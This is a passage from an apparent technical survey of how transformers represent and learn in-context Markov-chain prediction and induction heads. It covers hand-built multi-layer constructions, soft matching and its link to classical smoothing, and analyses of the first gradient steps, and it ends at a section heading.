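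Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues proved a similar bound in *Transformers on Markov Data* (2024) for a prediction rule that counts what followed earlier occurrences of the last three tokens. To match the rule's frequencies to within $1/(3T)$ on every sequence of length $T$, a one-layer network with $H$ heads and vectors of length $d$ must satisfy $2pH + dp + 2 \ge T/3$. The bound covers networks with feed-forward layers and layer normalization, a step that rescales each vector to a standard size.

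### Matching several tokens

In an order-$k$ chain, the next token depends on the last $k$ tokens, so the trigram chains of the previous section have order 2. The natural extension of the bigram rule finds every earlier occurrence of the last $k$ tokens and returns the frequencies of the tokens that followed. To apply this rule, the network must make the preceding $k$ tokens available at every position.

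The direct way to match the last $k$ tokens is to use $k$ heads in the first layer, each copying the token at a different distance into its own block of coordinates. The second layer then adds one to a position's score for each copied token that agrees with the current context. Only an exact match scores $k$, and multiplying the scores by a large constant concentrates attention on exact matches. Since Edelman and colleagues' single-head networks never did better than the bigram predictor on trigram chains, it seemed in early 2024 that the number of heads had to grow with $k$.

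Rajaraman and colleagues showed that depth can replace the extra heads. In the first layer of their attention-only construction, each position attends equally to itself and its predecessor, gathering two tokens. In the second, it attends equally to itself and the position two steps back, which has gathered two tokens of its own. Each layer doubles the number of tokens gathered. Attention mixes the tokens, but the residual stream keeps each position's earlier representation, so a linear map can subtract it and recover what came from the earlier position.

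Rajaraman and colleagues give the total depth as $\lceil \log_2(k+1) \rceil$ layers. For $k = 1$ this is one layer, which Sanford and colleagues' bound rules out for long sequences. The formula is correct for the layers that gather the $k+1$ tokens, but matching needs one more layer.

They also found a construction that works for any $k$ with three attention layers of one head each, plus feed-forward layers and layer normalization. A single head cannot keep $k$ tokens in separate blocks, so it adds them with different weights, much as digits are combined into a number. If the weights are proportional to $3^1, 3^2, \dots, 3^k$, with the largest on the oldest token, the sum determines all $k$ tokens and their order. One layer computes this sum for the $k$ tokens ending at each position, another computes it for the $k$ tokens just before that position, and the last layer compares the two.

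Layer normalization is essential for this comparison. When $k = 2$ and the last two tokens are a, b, a weight of 3/4 on the older token and 1/4 on the newer one gives the vector $(3/4, 1/4)$. Its inner product is 0.625 with itself but 0.75 with $(1, 0)$, the vector for a, a. Without normalization, attention would give more weight to the wrong history. Normalizing the vectors to unit length changes the scores to 1 for the exact match and 0.95 for a, a.

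The remaining gap is small, so the network has to multiply the scores by about 58 to give an exact match 20 times the weight of the history a, a. With one head per distance, a factor of 3 would be enough, because each mismatched token lowers the score by a full unit. The problem gets worse as $k$ grows, because the guaranteed distance between the vectors of two different histories shrinks as $3^{-k}$.

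Rajaraman and colleagues also trained standard transformers with one head per layer. With enough training, two layers learned chains of order 4, and three layers learned chains of order 8, the highest they tried. The three-layer construction explains the three-layer result, but not how two layers learned chains of order 4.

Ekbote, Makkuva and colleagues (2025), in *What One Cannot, Two Can*, closed that gap. They first put the two summing heads side by side in one layer, which reduces the depth to two. They then removed one of these heads by letting the feed-forward layers do its work. Let $v_n$ be the weighted sum of the $k$ tokens before position $n$, and let $u_n$ be the sum of the $k$ tokens that end at $n$. Before scaling,

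$$v_n = \sum_{i=1}^{k} 3^i e_{z_{n-i}}, \qquad u_n = \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} 3^i e_{z_{n-i}} = v_n - 3^k e_{z_{n-k}} + e_{z_n} .$$

Once the head has computed $v_n$, the network can obtain $u_n$ by dropping the oldest token and adding the current one. The oldest token always carries more than two thirds of the total weight, so a feed-forward layer can isolate its entry by subtracting a threshold from every entry and setting negative results to zero. Layer normalization then restores that entry to one.

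The table lists what each construction includes. All of them use relative positions and have a single head in the matching layer.

| Construction | Attention layers | Heads in first layer | Feed-forward layers and normalization | Vector length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rajaraman and colleagues | 2 | $k$ | neither | $(k+2)S + k + 1$ |
| Rajaraman and colleagues | $\lceil \log_2(k+1) \rceil$ to gather, 1 to match | 1 | neither | at most $2k(S+1) + S$ |
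| Rajaraman and colleagues | 3 | 1 | both | proportional to $S$ |
| Ekbote and colleagues | 2 | 2 | normalization; feed-forward layers optional | $6S + 3$ |
| Ekbote and colleagues | 2 | 1 | both | $6S + 3$ |

In the last row, "two layers" means two attention layers. The construction places three feed-forward layers between them, or two if the network also normalizes its queries and keys. The number of bits needed to store each value grows with $k$ and with the logarithm of the sequence length.

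Rajaraman and colleagues also proved a limit on attention-only networks. They assumed that attention in every layer before the last depends only on position, as it largely did in a network they trained on order-1 chains. Under this assumption, a two-layer network with $k - 3$ or fewer heads in its first layer cannot single out exact matches of $k$ tokens. One head is therefore too few from order 4 onward, where their trained two-layer network succeeded with the help of feed-forward layers and normalization. The theorem does not settle whether an attention-only network could compute the frequencies without singling out exact matches. It also does not cover order 2, so the failure of Edelman and colleagues' single-head networks on trigram chains remains unexplained.

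All these constructions assume that the same distances matter in every sequence. *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) gives a three-layer network that approximates the best predictor for chains in which the network must infer from the context how much each distance matters.

### Soft matching

The hand-built networks discussed so far produce raw frequencies by making the attention infinitely sharp. D'Angelo and colleagues derived an exact formula for the softer attention from the previous section, which also gives weight to partial matches.

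Their network is a disentangled transformer with $k$ copying heads in the first layer, one matching head in the second and no feed-forward layers. At each position $s$, the matching head compares the $k$ tokens before $s$ with the last $k$ tokens of the context. Let $M$ be the set of places where they agree, with place 1 the most recent token. Agreement at place $r$ adds $\beta_r$ to the score. After the softmax, a position's weight is proportional to $e^{\beta_M}$, where $\beta_M$ is the sum of $\beta_r$ over the places in $M$. If $N_M$ counts the positions that agree in exactly the places $M$, and $N_M(j)$ counts those among them that hold token $j$, the predicted probability of $j$ is

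$$f_j = \frac{e^{\kappa}/S + \sum_{M} e^{\beta_M} N_M(j)}{e^{\kappa} + \sum_{M} e^{\beta_M} N_M} .$$

The two terms with $\kappa$ come from the start token that supplies pseudo-counts. Its vector has $1/S$ in every entry, so its score is $\kappa$ in every context and it adds $e^{\kappa}/S$ to the numerator.

For $k = 1$ there is a single matching strength $\beta$. Consider again the context 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 3, 1. The first token has no predecessor, so the head chooses among the last six. Three of them follow a 1, namely 2, 2 and 3, and each has weight $e^\beta$. The other three are all 1s, with weight 1. Without a start token,

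$$f_1 = \frac{3}{3 + 3e^\beta}, \qquad f_2 = \frac{2e^\beta}{3 + 3e^\beta}, \qquad f_3 = \frac{e^\beta}{3 + 3e^\beta} .$$

The table shows the predictions for several settings. In the last column, the add-one estimates serve as the true probabilities, as in the earlier table for this context.

| Setting | Next is 1 | Next is 2 | Next is 3 | Expected loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $e^\beta = 1$ | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1.82 |
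| $e^\beta = 5$ | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 1.47 |
| $e^\beta = 9$ | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.50 |
| $e^\beta \to \infty$ | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | infinite |
| $e^\beta \to \infty$, start token with $e^\kappa = 3e^\beta$ | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1.46 |

The first row gives the frequency of each token among the last six, and the fourth gives the raw bigram frequencies. In the last row, the start token adds $e^\beta$ to the weight of each of the three possible predictions, which amounts to Laplace's add-one rule. Adding $\alpha$ imaginary observations per token in an order-$k$ chain requires $e^\kappa = \alpha S e^{k\beta}$.

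Without any start token, soft matching at $e^\beta = 5$ comes within about 0.01 bits of the best possible loss. That value suits this particular context, but the result shows that partial attention to the wrong positions can have nearly the same effect as pseudo-counts.

### A link to older language models

Before neural networks, language models based on counting had the same problem of rare matches. Jelinek–Mercer smoothing, which dates from 1980, mixes the predictions from longer and shorter histories in proportions fixed in advance. D'Angelo and colleagues show that soft matching is also a mixture. For $k = 1$ and no start token,

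$$f_j = (1 - \lambda)\,(\text{unigram frequency of } j) + \lambda\,(\text{bigram frequency of } j), \qquad \lambda = \frac{(e^\beta - 1)\,N}{n + (e^\beta - 1)\,N},$$

where $n$ is the number of positions the head can choose from and $N$ is the number that match. In the example with $e^\beta = 9$, $n = 6$ and $N = 3$, so $\lambda = 24/30 = 0.8$. If only one position had matched, $\lambda$ would have been $8/14$, or 0.57, and with no match at all it would be zero. The circuit thus relies less on the bigram frequencies when it has less evidence for them, with no change to its weights. The classical method would need a separate rule to do this.

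For longer histories, classical methods drop the oldest tokens first, while soft matching also counts positions where an older token agrees and a more recent one does not.

The best matching strength depends on context length. D'Angelo and colleagues derive an approximate formula by choosing $\beta$ so that partial matches contribute, on average, as much as the ideal pseudo-counts. For order-2 chains with five states and a uniform prior, the formula gives $e^\beta \approx 8$ at 64 tokens and 85 at 1,024 tokens. A short context contains few exact matches, so the network should give partial matches more weight. The derivation treats all histories as equally likely and independent of one another, which is only roughly true. Finding the best values exactly is an open problem.

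### Tests on trained networks

D'Angelo and colleagues tested the theory on these order-2, five-state chains. They compared their hand-built network with a trained disentangled transformer and with a standard two-layer transformer with vectors of length 64, feed-forward layers and layer normalization. Training lasted a million updates, with 32 sequences per update and a loss on the last token only. They measured the KL divergence between each network's predictions and the true transition probabilities.

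When the rows of transition probabilities were independent, the hand-built network with $\beta = 100$ and no start token behaved like raw counting and did badly on short contexts. Setting $\beta$ by the formula, or adding a start token while keeping $\beta = 100$, brought it close to the best possible predictor. The trained networks came similarly close in both cases.

For the chains with related rows, where histories ending in the same token have similar transition probabilities, the hand-built network had only two trainable numbers, $\beta_1$ for the most recent token and $\beta_2$ for the one before it. It matched both fully trained networks, and all three did better than adding any fixed pseudo-count. This comparison is the most persuasive part of the evidence because it suggests that the thousands of other weights in the larger networks contribute little. The learned $\beta_1$ was larger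 than $\beta_2$, which makes sense because a match on the most recent token is more informative in these chains.

The tests provide less evidence about whether training discovers the circuit unaided. D'Angelo and colleagues display the weights of one trained network without a start token. Its first layer began as a set of copying heads, so training did not have to find those heads, though it could have changed them.

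### From possible weights to trained weights

A symmetry argument explains why the constructions compare tokens with identity matrices. Renaming the states of a random Markov chain doesn't change the distribution of the training data, so the data introduce no differences between states into the population gradient. D'Angelo and colleagues proved that if a disentangled transformer starts with weights that respect this symmetry, such as zeros, idealized training with infinitely small steps preserves it. If the first layer also consists of copying heads throughout training, each block of the matching matrix must be a multiple of the identity plus a constant. The softmax cancels the constant, which leaves only a test of whether two tokens are equal. Symmetry doesn't determine whether the multiple grows or how large it becomes.

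Training may also find weights like those in the constructions for higher-order chains. Ekbote and colleagues trained a two-layer, single-head transformer on order-3 chains. Its first layer attended to the previous three tokens, with the most weight on the oldest, as in their construction. But they point out that their theorem doesn't guarantee gradient descent will reach such a solution. Their proof about training covers only order-1 chains and a simplified network in which most of the weights are already in place.

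The same gap between what a network can express and what it has learned exists for the simplest chains. Edelman and colleagues' two-layer networks go through a unigram plateau even though some setting of their weights expresses the bigram predictor. The construction gives those weights, but it does not explain why gradient descent moves towards them or how long it takes to reach them.

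## The first gradient steps, with weight matrices read as memories

Before training, a transformer's attention is almost uniform and its predictions are close to chance, so the first gradients are much easier to calculate than later ones. Bietti and colleagues used this to work out what the first gradient steps store in a two-layer transformer trained on the trigger task. Edelman and colleagues did a similar calculation for Markov chains.

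### A matrix as a store of associations

Take two sets of random vectors $u_i$ and $v_j$ of length $d$, whose entries are independent Gaussians with variance $1/d$. When $d$ is large, each vector has a norm close to 1, and the inner product of two different vectors is only of order $1/\sqrt{d}$. The vectors are therefore nearly orthogonal. Bietti and colleagues read a weight matrix as an associative memory, a weighted sum of outer products of such vectors:

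$$W = \sum_{i,j} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j u_i^\top, \qquad v_j^\top W u_i \approx \alpha_{ij} .$$

Testing the matrix on the pair $(i, j)$ returns roughly the weight of that pair, because every other term contains an inner product of two nearly orthogonal vectors. For example, if $d = 128$ and the matrix links each of 65 inputs to its own output with weight 1, a correct pair scores about 1, while the scores of incorrect pairs are centered on zero with a standard deviation of about 0.14.

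Multiplying a vector by a random matrix gives a new vector of about the same norm, nearly orthogonal to the original. A frozen random matrix can therefore write a copy of a token into the residual stream without disturbing the token's own embedding.

The memory is linear, so when its input is a sum of vectors, its output is the sum of the outputs for each vector. A vector with no stored association, such as one for a position that is irrelevant to the prediction, contributes nothing. Giving a combination of two inputs an output other than the sum of their separate outputs requires a nonlinear layer.

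### Four memories that solve the trigger task

Bietti and colleagues simplified the transformer so that each trained matrix had one identifiable function. They froze the token, position and output embeddings, as well as $W_V^1$, $W_O^1$ and $W_V^2$, at random values, where the superscript gives the layer. They also set both query matrices to the identity, so the attention score from position $t$ to position $s$ is $x_t^\top W_K x_s$. They trained only $W_K^1$, $W_K^2$, $W_O^2$ and the matrix $W_F$ of a linear feed-forward layer after the second attention layer.

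Write $w_E(k)$ for the input embedding of token $k$, $w_U(k)$ for its output embedding, and $\Phi_1 = W_O^1 W_V^1$ for the frozen map that the first layer applies to the tokens it copies. Three memories then form the induction head:

$$W_K^1 = \sum_{t \ge 2} p_t\, p_{t-1}^\top, \qquad W_K^2 = \sum_{k \in Q} w_E(k)\,\bigl(\Phi_1 w_E(k)\bigr)^\top, \qquad W_O^2 = \sum_{k} w_U(k)\,\bigl(W_V^2 w_E(k)\bigr)^\top .$$

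Here $Q$ is the set of tokens that can be triggers. Suppose the context is a, b, …, a. $W_K^1$ matches b's position with the one before it, so the first layer copies $\Phi_1 w_E(a)$ to b's position. At the final a, $W_K^2$ matches $w_E(a)$ with that copy, so the second layer attends to b. $W_O^2$ then converts the retrieved vector $W_V^2 w_E(b)$ into the output embedding of b. Scaling up $W_K^1$ and $W_K^2$ sharpens the attention.

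The feed-forward layer can store the fixed bigram model, with $\pi_b(j \mid i)$ the probability that $j$ follows $i$:

$$W_F = \sum_{i,j} \log \pi_b(j \mid i)\; w_U(j)\, w_E(i)^\top .$$

If the triggers never change, one can leave them out of this sum, and the induction head alone then determines what follows a trigger. If they change between sequences, the two predictions add. Wang and Sato (2025), in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, calculated the result for sharp attention. Apart from a correction for the first token, the score of token $v$ after trigger $q$ is

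$$\log \pi_b(v \mid q) + \tau\, \frac{f(v)}{\sum_{v'} f(v')},$$

where $f(v)$ counts how often $v$ has followed $q$ in the context and $\tau$ is the readout strength, the factor that scales $W_O^2$. Suppose one token follows $q$ with probability 0.5 in the fixed bigram model, and another has probability 0.01 but has followed $q$ every time in this context. The second token wins only if $\tau$ exceeds $\log 50$, or about 3.9.

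When neither candidate is familiar from training, the formula favors the one that appears more often in the context. Wang and Sato tested this on a transformer trained on capital-country pairs, using 1,000 prompts in which two unfamiliar candidates followed the same capital. The preferred candidate switched when the two counts were nearly equal.

### Why gradient descent stores associations

So far the memories are only a construction. To see why training would produce them, suppose that a single matrix $W$ predicts the next token $y$ from a token $z$, with all embeddings fixed. The score of token $k$ is $w_U(k)^\top W w_E(z)$, and its derivative with respect to $W$ is the outer product $w_U(k)\, w_E(z)^\top$. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to that score is the predicted probability of $k$, minus 1 if $k$ is the correct token. Multiplying the two and averaging over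 the data gives the first lemma of Bietti and colleagues:

$$\nabla L(W) = \sum_k \mathbb{E}_z\Bigl[\bigl(\hat p(k \mid z) - p(k \mid z)\bigr)\, w_U(k)\, w_E(z)^\top\Bigr] .$$

Gradient descent subtracts this gradient, so it strengthens the link from $z$ to $k$ when the predicted probability of $k$ after $z$ is too low and weakens it when that probability is too high. After any number of steps, $W$ is a weighted sum of outer products plus a multiple of the initial matrix. The loss is convex in $W$, so gradient descent with suitable step sizes moves towards the minimum, where the predicted probabilities match the true ones if the embeddings are nearly orthogonal. $W_F$ can learn the fixed bigram statistics in this way.

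The input to a matrix inside a transformer is usually a sum of many vectors, most of them irrelevant. The second lemma covers an arbitrary input $x$:

$$\nabla L(W) = \sum_k p(y = k)\, w_U(k)\, (\hat\mu_k - \mu_k)^\top, \qquad \mu_k = \mathbb{E}[x \mid y = k], \qquad \hat\mu_k = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\hat p(k \mid x)\, x]}{p(y = k)} .$$

If $W$ starts at zero and all $N$ labels are equally common, every predicted probability is $1/N$ and $\hat\mu_k$ is simply the overall average input $\bar\mu$. A step of size $\eta$ then gives

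$$W = \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_k w_U(k)\,(\mu_k - \bar\mu)^\top .$$

The step stores only the difference between the average input for label $k$ and the average input overall. Any part of the input whose average doesn't depend on the label cancels.

Bietti and colleagues illustrate this with the input $x = w_E(y) + p_t$, the embedding of the label plus that of a random position. The average position vector is the same for every label, so it disappears from $\mu_k - \bar\mu$, which leaves $w_E(k)$ minus the average token embedding. With exactly orthogonal vectors, the score of label $k$ after one step is

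$$w_U(k)^\top W\,(w_E(y) + p_t) = \frac{\eta}{N}\Bigl(\mathbf{1}\{k = y\} - \frac{1}{N}\Bigr) .$$

The correct label has the highest score at every position, so a single step produces a perfect classifier. But the cancellation requires averaging over all the data. In a small batch, some labels would occur more often at certain positions by chance, and the step would store those correlations too.

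### Three steps, from the output backwards

Bietti and colleagues apply this reasoning to the whole induction head in their main theorem. They assume one trigger per sequence and uniform distributions over the $N$ tokens, and count the loss only at position $T$, where the trigger appears for the second time. They leave out $W_F$ because they expect it to learn the fixed bigrams early, after which most of the remaining loss comes from the triggers. They start the other three matrices at zero and update each in turn with one gradient step on the population loss.

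The first gradient step trains the output matrix $W_O^2$. Both layers still attend evenly, so the matrix's input is roughly an average over the sequence. The correct output $y$ always appears in the sequence, right after the first trigger, and the averages of all other features don't depend on $y$. By the second lemma, the step therefore links each token's value vector $W_V^2 w_E(k)$ to its output embedding $w_U(k)$, with strength $\alpha = \eta/(NT)$.

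It also stores a link from $\Phi_1 w_E(k)$, because the first layer's averages include the output token. If the output first appears halfway through the sequence, this link is about 0.7 times as strong as the wanted one. The unwanted link should matter less once attention becomes selective.

Although $W_O^2$ now holds the right associations, the predictions are still close to chance. Each token in the context slightly raises its own probability, and nothing distinguishes the correct token from the others.

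Next comes the matching matrix $W_K^2$. More attention to position $s$ is useful to the extent that the value there raises the score of the correct token relative to the others. At uniform attention, this benefit is

$$g_s = \sum_k \bigl(\mathbf{1}\{y = k\} - \hat p_k\bigr)\, w_U(k)^\top W_O^2 W_V^2\, x_s \;\approx\; \alpha\Bigl(\mathbf{1}\{z_s = y\} - \frac{1}{N}\Bigr) .$$

The approximation holds only after the first step, because while $W_O^2$ is zero, every $g_s$ is zero and $W_K^2$ has no gradient. After that step, the benefit $g_s$ is positive only at positions that contain the correct output, and the gradient links the trigger at the end of the sequence to whatever distinguishes the keys at those positions from the average key.

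In this step, Bietti and colleagues use only the first layer's output as keys. Since the first layer still averages, the key at position $s$ contains a copy of every token up to $s$, each with weight $1/s$. In a 256-token sequence where the output first appears at position 128, the trigger's copy has weight 1/128 in the key at that position, but only about 1/360 in the average key, which includes the positions before the trigger appeared. This difference is enough for the step to link each trigger to its own copy.

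The published bound on the errors is loose. The signal is of order $1/T$ and the error is at most of order $T/N$, so the proof requires a vocabulary size $N$ much larger than $T^2$. The experiments used 65 characters and sequences of 256 tokens, so $N$ was far smaller than $T^2$. Bietti and colleagues note that a finer argument could tighten the bound.

The first layer's matrix $W_K^1$ comes last. The predictions are still poor, because every position after the first trigger contains some of the trigger's copy, so the second layer attends to all of them. If position $t$ attends more to position $s$, the key at $t$ contains more of token $z_s$. That helps when $z_s$ is the trigger, which the second layer now matches, and $z_t$ is the correct output, which the output matrix now converts into the right prediction. These two tokens are always adjacent. Writing $t_q$ for the position of the first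 trigger and $\alpha'$ for the matching strength from the second step, the score that position $t$ gives to position $s$ is approximately

$$\frac{\eta\,\alpha\,\alpha'\,(T-1)}{T^2\, t}\left\{ P(t_q = t-1)\Bigl(\mathbf{1}\{s = t-1\} - \frac{1}{t}\Bigr) + O\Bigl(\frac{1}{N}\Bigr)\right\} .$$

The score is highest for the preceding position, which makes the layer a previous-token head, and a large enough step makes its attention sharp. The calculation replaces the second layer's softmax with its linear approximation around zero. Because of the factor $\alpha\alpha'$, the first layer has no gradient here unless both later memories have already begun to form, which is why the order matters.

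Ordinary training, in which Bietti and colleagues trained all the matrices together, partly supported this order. They measured recall, the share of inputs for which a memory gives its highest score to the correct partner. Recall in $W_O^2$ rose early, but this improved in-context predictions only slightly, and the full circuit took longer to form. Later, $W_O^2$ and $W_F$ began to compete and drifted somewhat from the hand-built memories. Experiments that freeze one matrix at a time, described in a later section, test the order more directly.

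### Absolute and relative positions

The final formula contains a factor $1/t$ because the first layer initially spreads the attention of position $t$ over $t$ positions. If the first trigger is equally likely to appear anywhere, the score for the previous token is about 18 times as large at position 10 as at position 200. In practice, the first occurrence of a trigger also tends to come early, which lowers the scores at late positions further. As this predicts, the networks that Bietti and colleagues trained learned the associations for early positions much faster.

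Wang and Sato attribute this weakness to absolute position vectors, which make the network learn to attend to position 199 from position 200 separately from learning to attend to position 9 from position 10. They repeated the three-step calculation with relative positions, where one vector $r_{-1}$ stands for "one step back" wherever it occurs. The step then stores a link between each token and $r_{-1}$, and evidence from every position contributes to that link. The link is equally strong wherever the network later uses it.

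They trained both kinds of network on sequences of 256 tokens. The network with relative positions stored over 90% of the desired previous-token associations, while the one with absolute positions missed most of those beyond position 128. They also trained both kinds on 128 tokens and tested them on 256. The attention score for the previous token fell from 0.55 over the first 128 positions to 0.20 over all 256 with absolute positions, but only from 0.95 to 0.93 with relative ones. The 256-token run is better evidence for the $1/t$ explanation, because training on 128 tokens leaves the later absolute positions untrained.

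When this architecture uses relative positions, the link starts from the token's embedding, so the previous-token head fails at a token that never appeared in training. A head that uses only absolute positions doesn't have this problem.

### When position competes with content

A gradient step stores whatever predicts the answer, which may include a shortcut. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song et al., 2025) studies sequences made of $\ell$ irrelevant tokens, a trigger, its output, another $\ell$ irrelevant tokens and the trigger again. The output is always at position $\ell + 2$ and the second trigger at position $2\ell + 3$. A network can predict every training sequence perfectly by learning which position to copy from, but this shortcut fails when the two gaps differ.

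The network has one attention layer, and its input already includes the previous token, which a previous-token head would otherwise have to supply. Training takes one large gradient step on the value matrix and then one step on the combined key-query matrix. With a single gap length and a single trigger, the second step stores both rules with equal strength. One rule links the final trigger to the position of the output, and the other links it to any position whose preceding token is that trigger.

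Varied data separates the two rules. Let $q_\ell$ be the probability of gap length $\ell$. A positional link gains only from sequences with its own gap length, so its strength is roughly proportional to $q_\ell/\ell$. A content link gains from all gap lengths, but only from sequences with its own trigger, a share $1/N_{\text{trg}}$ if there are $N_{\text{trg}}$ triggers. Kawata and colleagues therefore measure diversity by

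$$R = \frac{\max_\ell\, q_\ell/\ell}{\sum_\ell q_\ell/\ell} .$$

They proved that the network generalizes to sequences with unequal gaps when $R$ is below one threshold and fails on some of them when $R$ is above another. Both thresholds are proportional to $1/N_{\text{trg}}$. $R$ is 1 for a single gap length, 0.14 if the gap is equally likely to be any length from 10 to 19, and 0.04 if the range is 10 to 109.

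### The minimal model for Markov chains

For in-context Markov chains, Edelman and colleagues calculated the first gradient steps of their minimal model:

$$f(E) = \operatorname{mask}\bigl(E\, W_k\, (M E)^\top\bigr)\, E .$$

The rows of $E$ are the one-hot vectors of the tokens, and the mask removes future positions. $M$ stands in for the first layer. It is a lower-triangular matrix with $v_1$ on its diagonal, $v_2$ just below and so on, so $v_j$ weights the token $j-1$ steps back. $W_k$ stands in for the second layer's matching matrix. At position $p$, the score of state $i$ is

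$$f_{p,i} = \sum_{s \le p} \mathbf{1}\{z_s = i\} \sum_{r \le s} v_{s-r+1}\, (W_k)_{z_p,\, z_r} .$$

Each earlier occurrence of $i$ contributes an amount that depends on the tokens at or before it and on the current state.

| Rule | Positional weights | Matching matrix | Score of state $i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram | $v = (1, 0, 0, \dots)$ | all ones | number of occurrences of $i$ |
| Bigram | $v = (0, 1, 0, \dots)$ | identity | number of times $i$ followed the current state |

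The calculation uses two-state chains in which state 1 repeats with probability $a$ and state 2 with probability $b$, both drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. All entries of $v$ and $W_k$ start at the same small value $c$. The margin loss penalizes the model unless the correct state's score exceeds the other state's by a set amount. Edelman and colleagues make that amount large enough that the loss stays linear in the scores, which makes the gradients computable.

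After one population gradient step on sequences of length $t$, the entry of $W_k$ for current state $m$ and earlier state $l$ has grown, to leading order, by

$$c\,\eta\, \frac{(t+1)(t+2)}{6}\; \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\pi_m \pi_l\, (\pi_1 - \pi_2)\bigl(P_{m1} - \tfrac12\bigr)\Bigr],$$

where $\pi$ is the stationary distribution. The expectation is 0.045 on the diagonal and 0.011 off it. With $c = 0.02$, $\eta = 0.03$ and $t = 100$, these terms raise the diagonal entries from 0.02 to 0.067 and the others only to 0.032. $W_k$ has begun to favor matching states.

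This first bias comes from state frequencies. The difference between the two expectations is $\mathbb{E}[\pi_1 (\pi_1 - \pi_2)^2 (a - \tfrac12)]$, which is positive because state 1 tends to be common in chains where it is likely to repeat.

The positional weights learn much less from the first step. Let $n_j = t - j + 1$ be the number of positions that have a token $j - 1$ steps back. To leading order, $v_j$ grows by

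$$\frac{D\,c\,\eta}{2t}\; n_j\,(n_j + 1), \qquad D = \tfrac32 - \ln 4 \approx 0.11 .$$

While $W_k$ is constant, every $v_j$ only scales a count of tokens, and $v_1$ grows most because it applies to the most positions. For $t = 100$, $v_2$ grows only about 2% less. The step therefore makes the model slightly favor the current token but does not single out the position one back.

The model can therefore pass through the unigram rule if $W_k$ changes slowly, because the positional weights start small or the learning rate is low. $W_k$ then stays nearly constant while the first entry of $v$ grows relative to the others, which gives the unigram weights in the table. Edelman and colleagues believe a related mechanism produces the unigram plateau in transformers. Their own minimal model hardly stopped at the unigram rule in experiments, so the calculation shows a possible route to the plateau but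 doesn't establish that transformers take it.

They also repeated the first step with $a = b$, which makes both states equally common, so token frequencies don't help with prediction. The quadratic preference for the current token disappears, but the diagonal of $W_k$ still grows. This fits their finding that transformers learn faster on such data.

### Why odd distances grow

In the second step, $W_k$ has a stronger diagonal, so $v_j$ now affects how much weight goes to positions where the token $j - 1$ steps back matches the current state. Let $m = j - 1$ be that distance and $\lambda = a + b - 1$. For long sequences, the contribution of the diagonal to the growth of $v_j$ is proportional to

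$$4\,\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\pi_1^2\,\bigl(a - \tfrac12\bigr)\bigl(\pi_1 - \tfrac12 + \pi_2\, \lambda^m\bigr)\Bigr] .$$

| Steps back, $m$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the expression | 0.102 | 0.125 | 0.089 | 0.105 | 0.089 | 0.098 |

The position one step back now grows fastest, as Edelman and colleagues state in their lemma. One constant in their published proof has the wrong sign, but the conclusion is correct. Positions three and five steps back also grow more than their neighbors, though the bigram rule does not use them.

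The power of $\lambda$ explains the alternation. When $\lambda$ is positive, the chain tends to stay in the same state, and when it is negative, the chain tends to switch. An odd power keeps the sign of $\lambda$, so the relation between states three steps apart resembles the relation between neighbors. An even power is positive in both kinds of chain, so it doesn't distinguish them. The calculation predicts the odd-distance bias seen in the transformers' attention maps. I find this the strongest evidence for the minimal model, because nobody would have looked for such a useless pattern without the calculation.

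### Two steps that reach the bigram rule

A larger $v_2$ is not enough to produce the bigram rule, because all the other positional weights are still present. Edelman and colleagues showed that two steps can be enough by changing the data between them. The first step uses the original chains. The second uses only chains with $a = b$, where the shared value is drawn uniformly from the narrow interval between $\tfrac12 - \epsilon$ and $\tfrac12 + \epsilon$. Training on a planned sequence of different data is called curriculum learning.

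In the formal statement, the learning rate is of order $1/t^2$ in the first step and $1/t$ in the second. The second step also uses a weight decay of 1, which erases the existing weights, so the final weights come entirely from the second gradient. The first step still matters because it gives $W_k$ the diagonal bias on which that gradient depends. As $t \to \infty$, the output becomes

$$f_{p,i} = O(\epsilon^4) \sum_{s \le p} \mathbf{1}\{z_s = i\}\,\mathbf{1}\{z_{s-1} = z_p\} + O(\epsilon^6) .$$

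The sum is the bigram count. The unwanted terms are smaller by a factor of order $\epsilon^2$, so the rule is cleanest when the chains are nearly random, although its scores are then very small.

According to the paper's main text, the first learning rate must be larger, but in the formal statement and its proof the second rate is larger. The formal version also fits the plateau better, because if learning the positional weights takes a step about $t$ times as large as learning $W_k$, it should take much longer at a fixed learning rate.

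### From idealized steps to ordinary training

The idealized first step uses population gradients, which are exact averages, and approximating them may take a great deal of data. Kawata and colleagues extended their theorem to finite samples. For one gap length $\ell$, the number of sequences that guarantees a good first step grows as $N^5 \ell^2 / N_{\text{trg}}^2$, apart from logarithmic factors. With 65 tokens, $N^5$ alone exceeds a billion. The theorem gives a sufficient number of sequences, and training may succeed with far fewer.

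Some of the other simplifications look less serious. For example, Bietti and colleagues use a single matrix in their theory in place of the separate query and key matrices that standard transformers train. But they showed that a product of two matrices can store the same associations if each matrix starts at random and receives the kind of update that one gradient step would give it.

The fixed order of training is harder to defend. In Bietti and colleagues' theorem, two matrices stay fixed while the third is trained, so the theorem can't describe how the matrices interact when all three change at once. More recent work often keeps this kind of restriction. *Assign and Add* (2026) studies a transformer that looks up a variable's value and adds it to another number, modulo a fixed number. Its theory shows that training the second layer's key-query matrix produces the associative memory needed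 for the lookup, but assumes the first attention layer and the addition circuit are already in place.

*How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (2026) studies training on natural language. It approximates each gradient by its leading term and expresses the resulting weights through three kinds of statistics: which tokens follow each other, which are interchangeable, and which occur together over longer distances. The approximation applies only early in training.

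In most of these results, the theorist also chooses the step sizes and can make them large enough to sharpen the attention in one update. An ordinary run needs thousands of small updates, during which every gradient changes. The calculations therefore give the direction of the first changes and the order in which useful gradients appear, but not how long the plateau lasts.

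## Proofs that follow a whole training run

Since 2024, several papers have proved that training a simplified transformer can produce a complete induction head. Most of them rely on staged training, which updates one part of the network at a time and holds the rest fixed. A 2025 analysis instead trains all the weights at once. The two approaches lead to opposite conclusions about which layer learns first.

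All these theorems use the population gradient, and most also replace gradient descent with gradient flow, its limit for infinitely small steps.

### Finding the position to copy from

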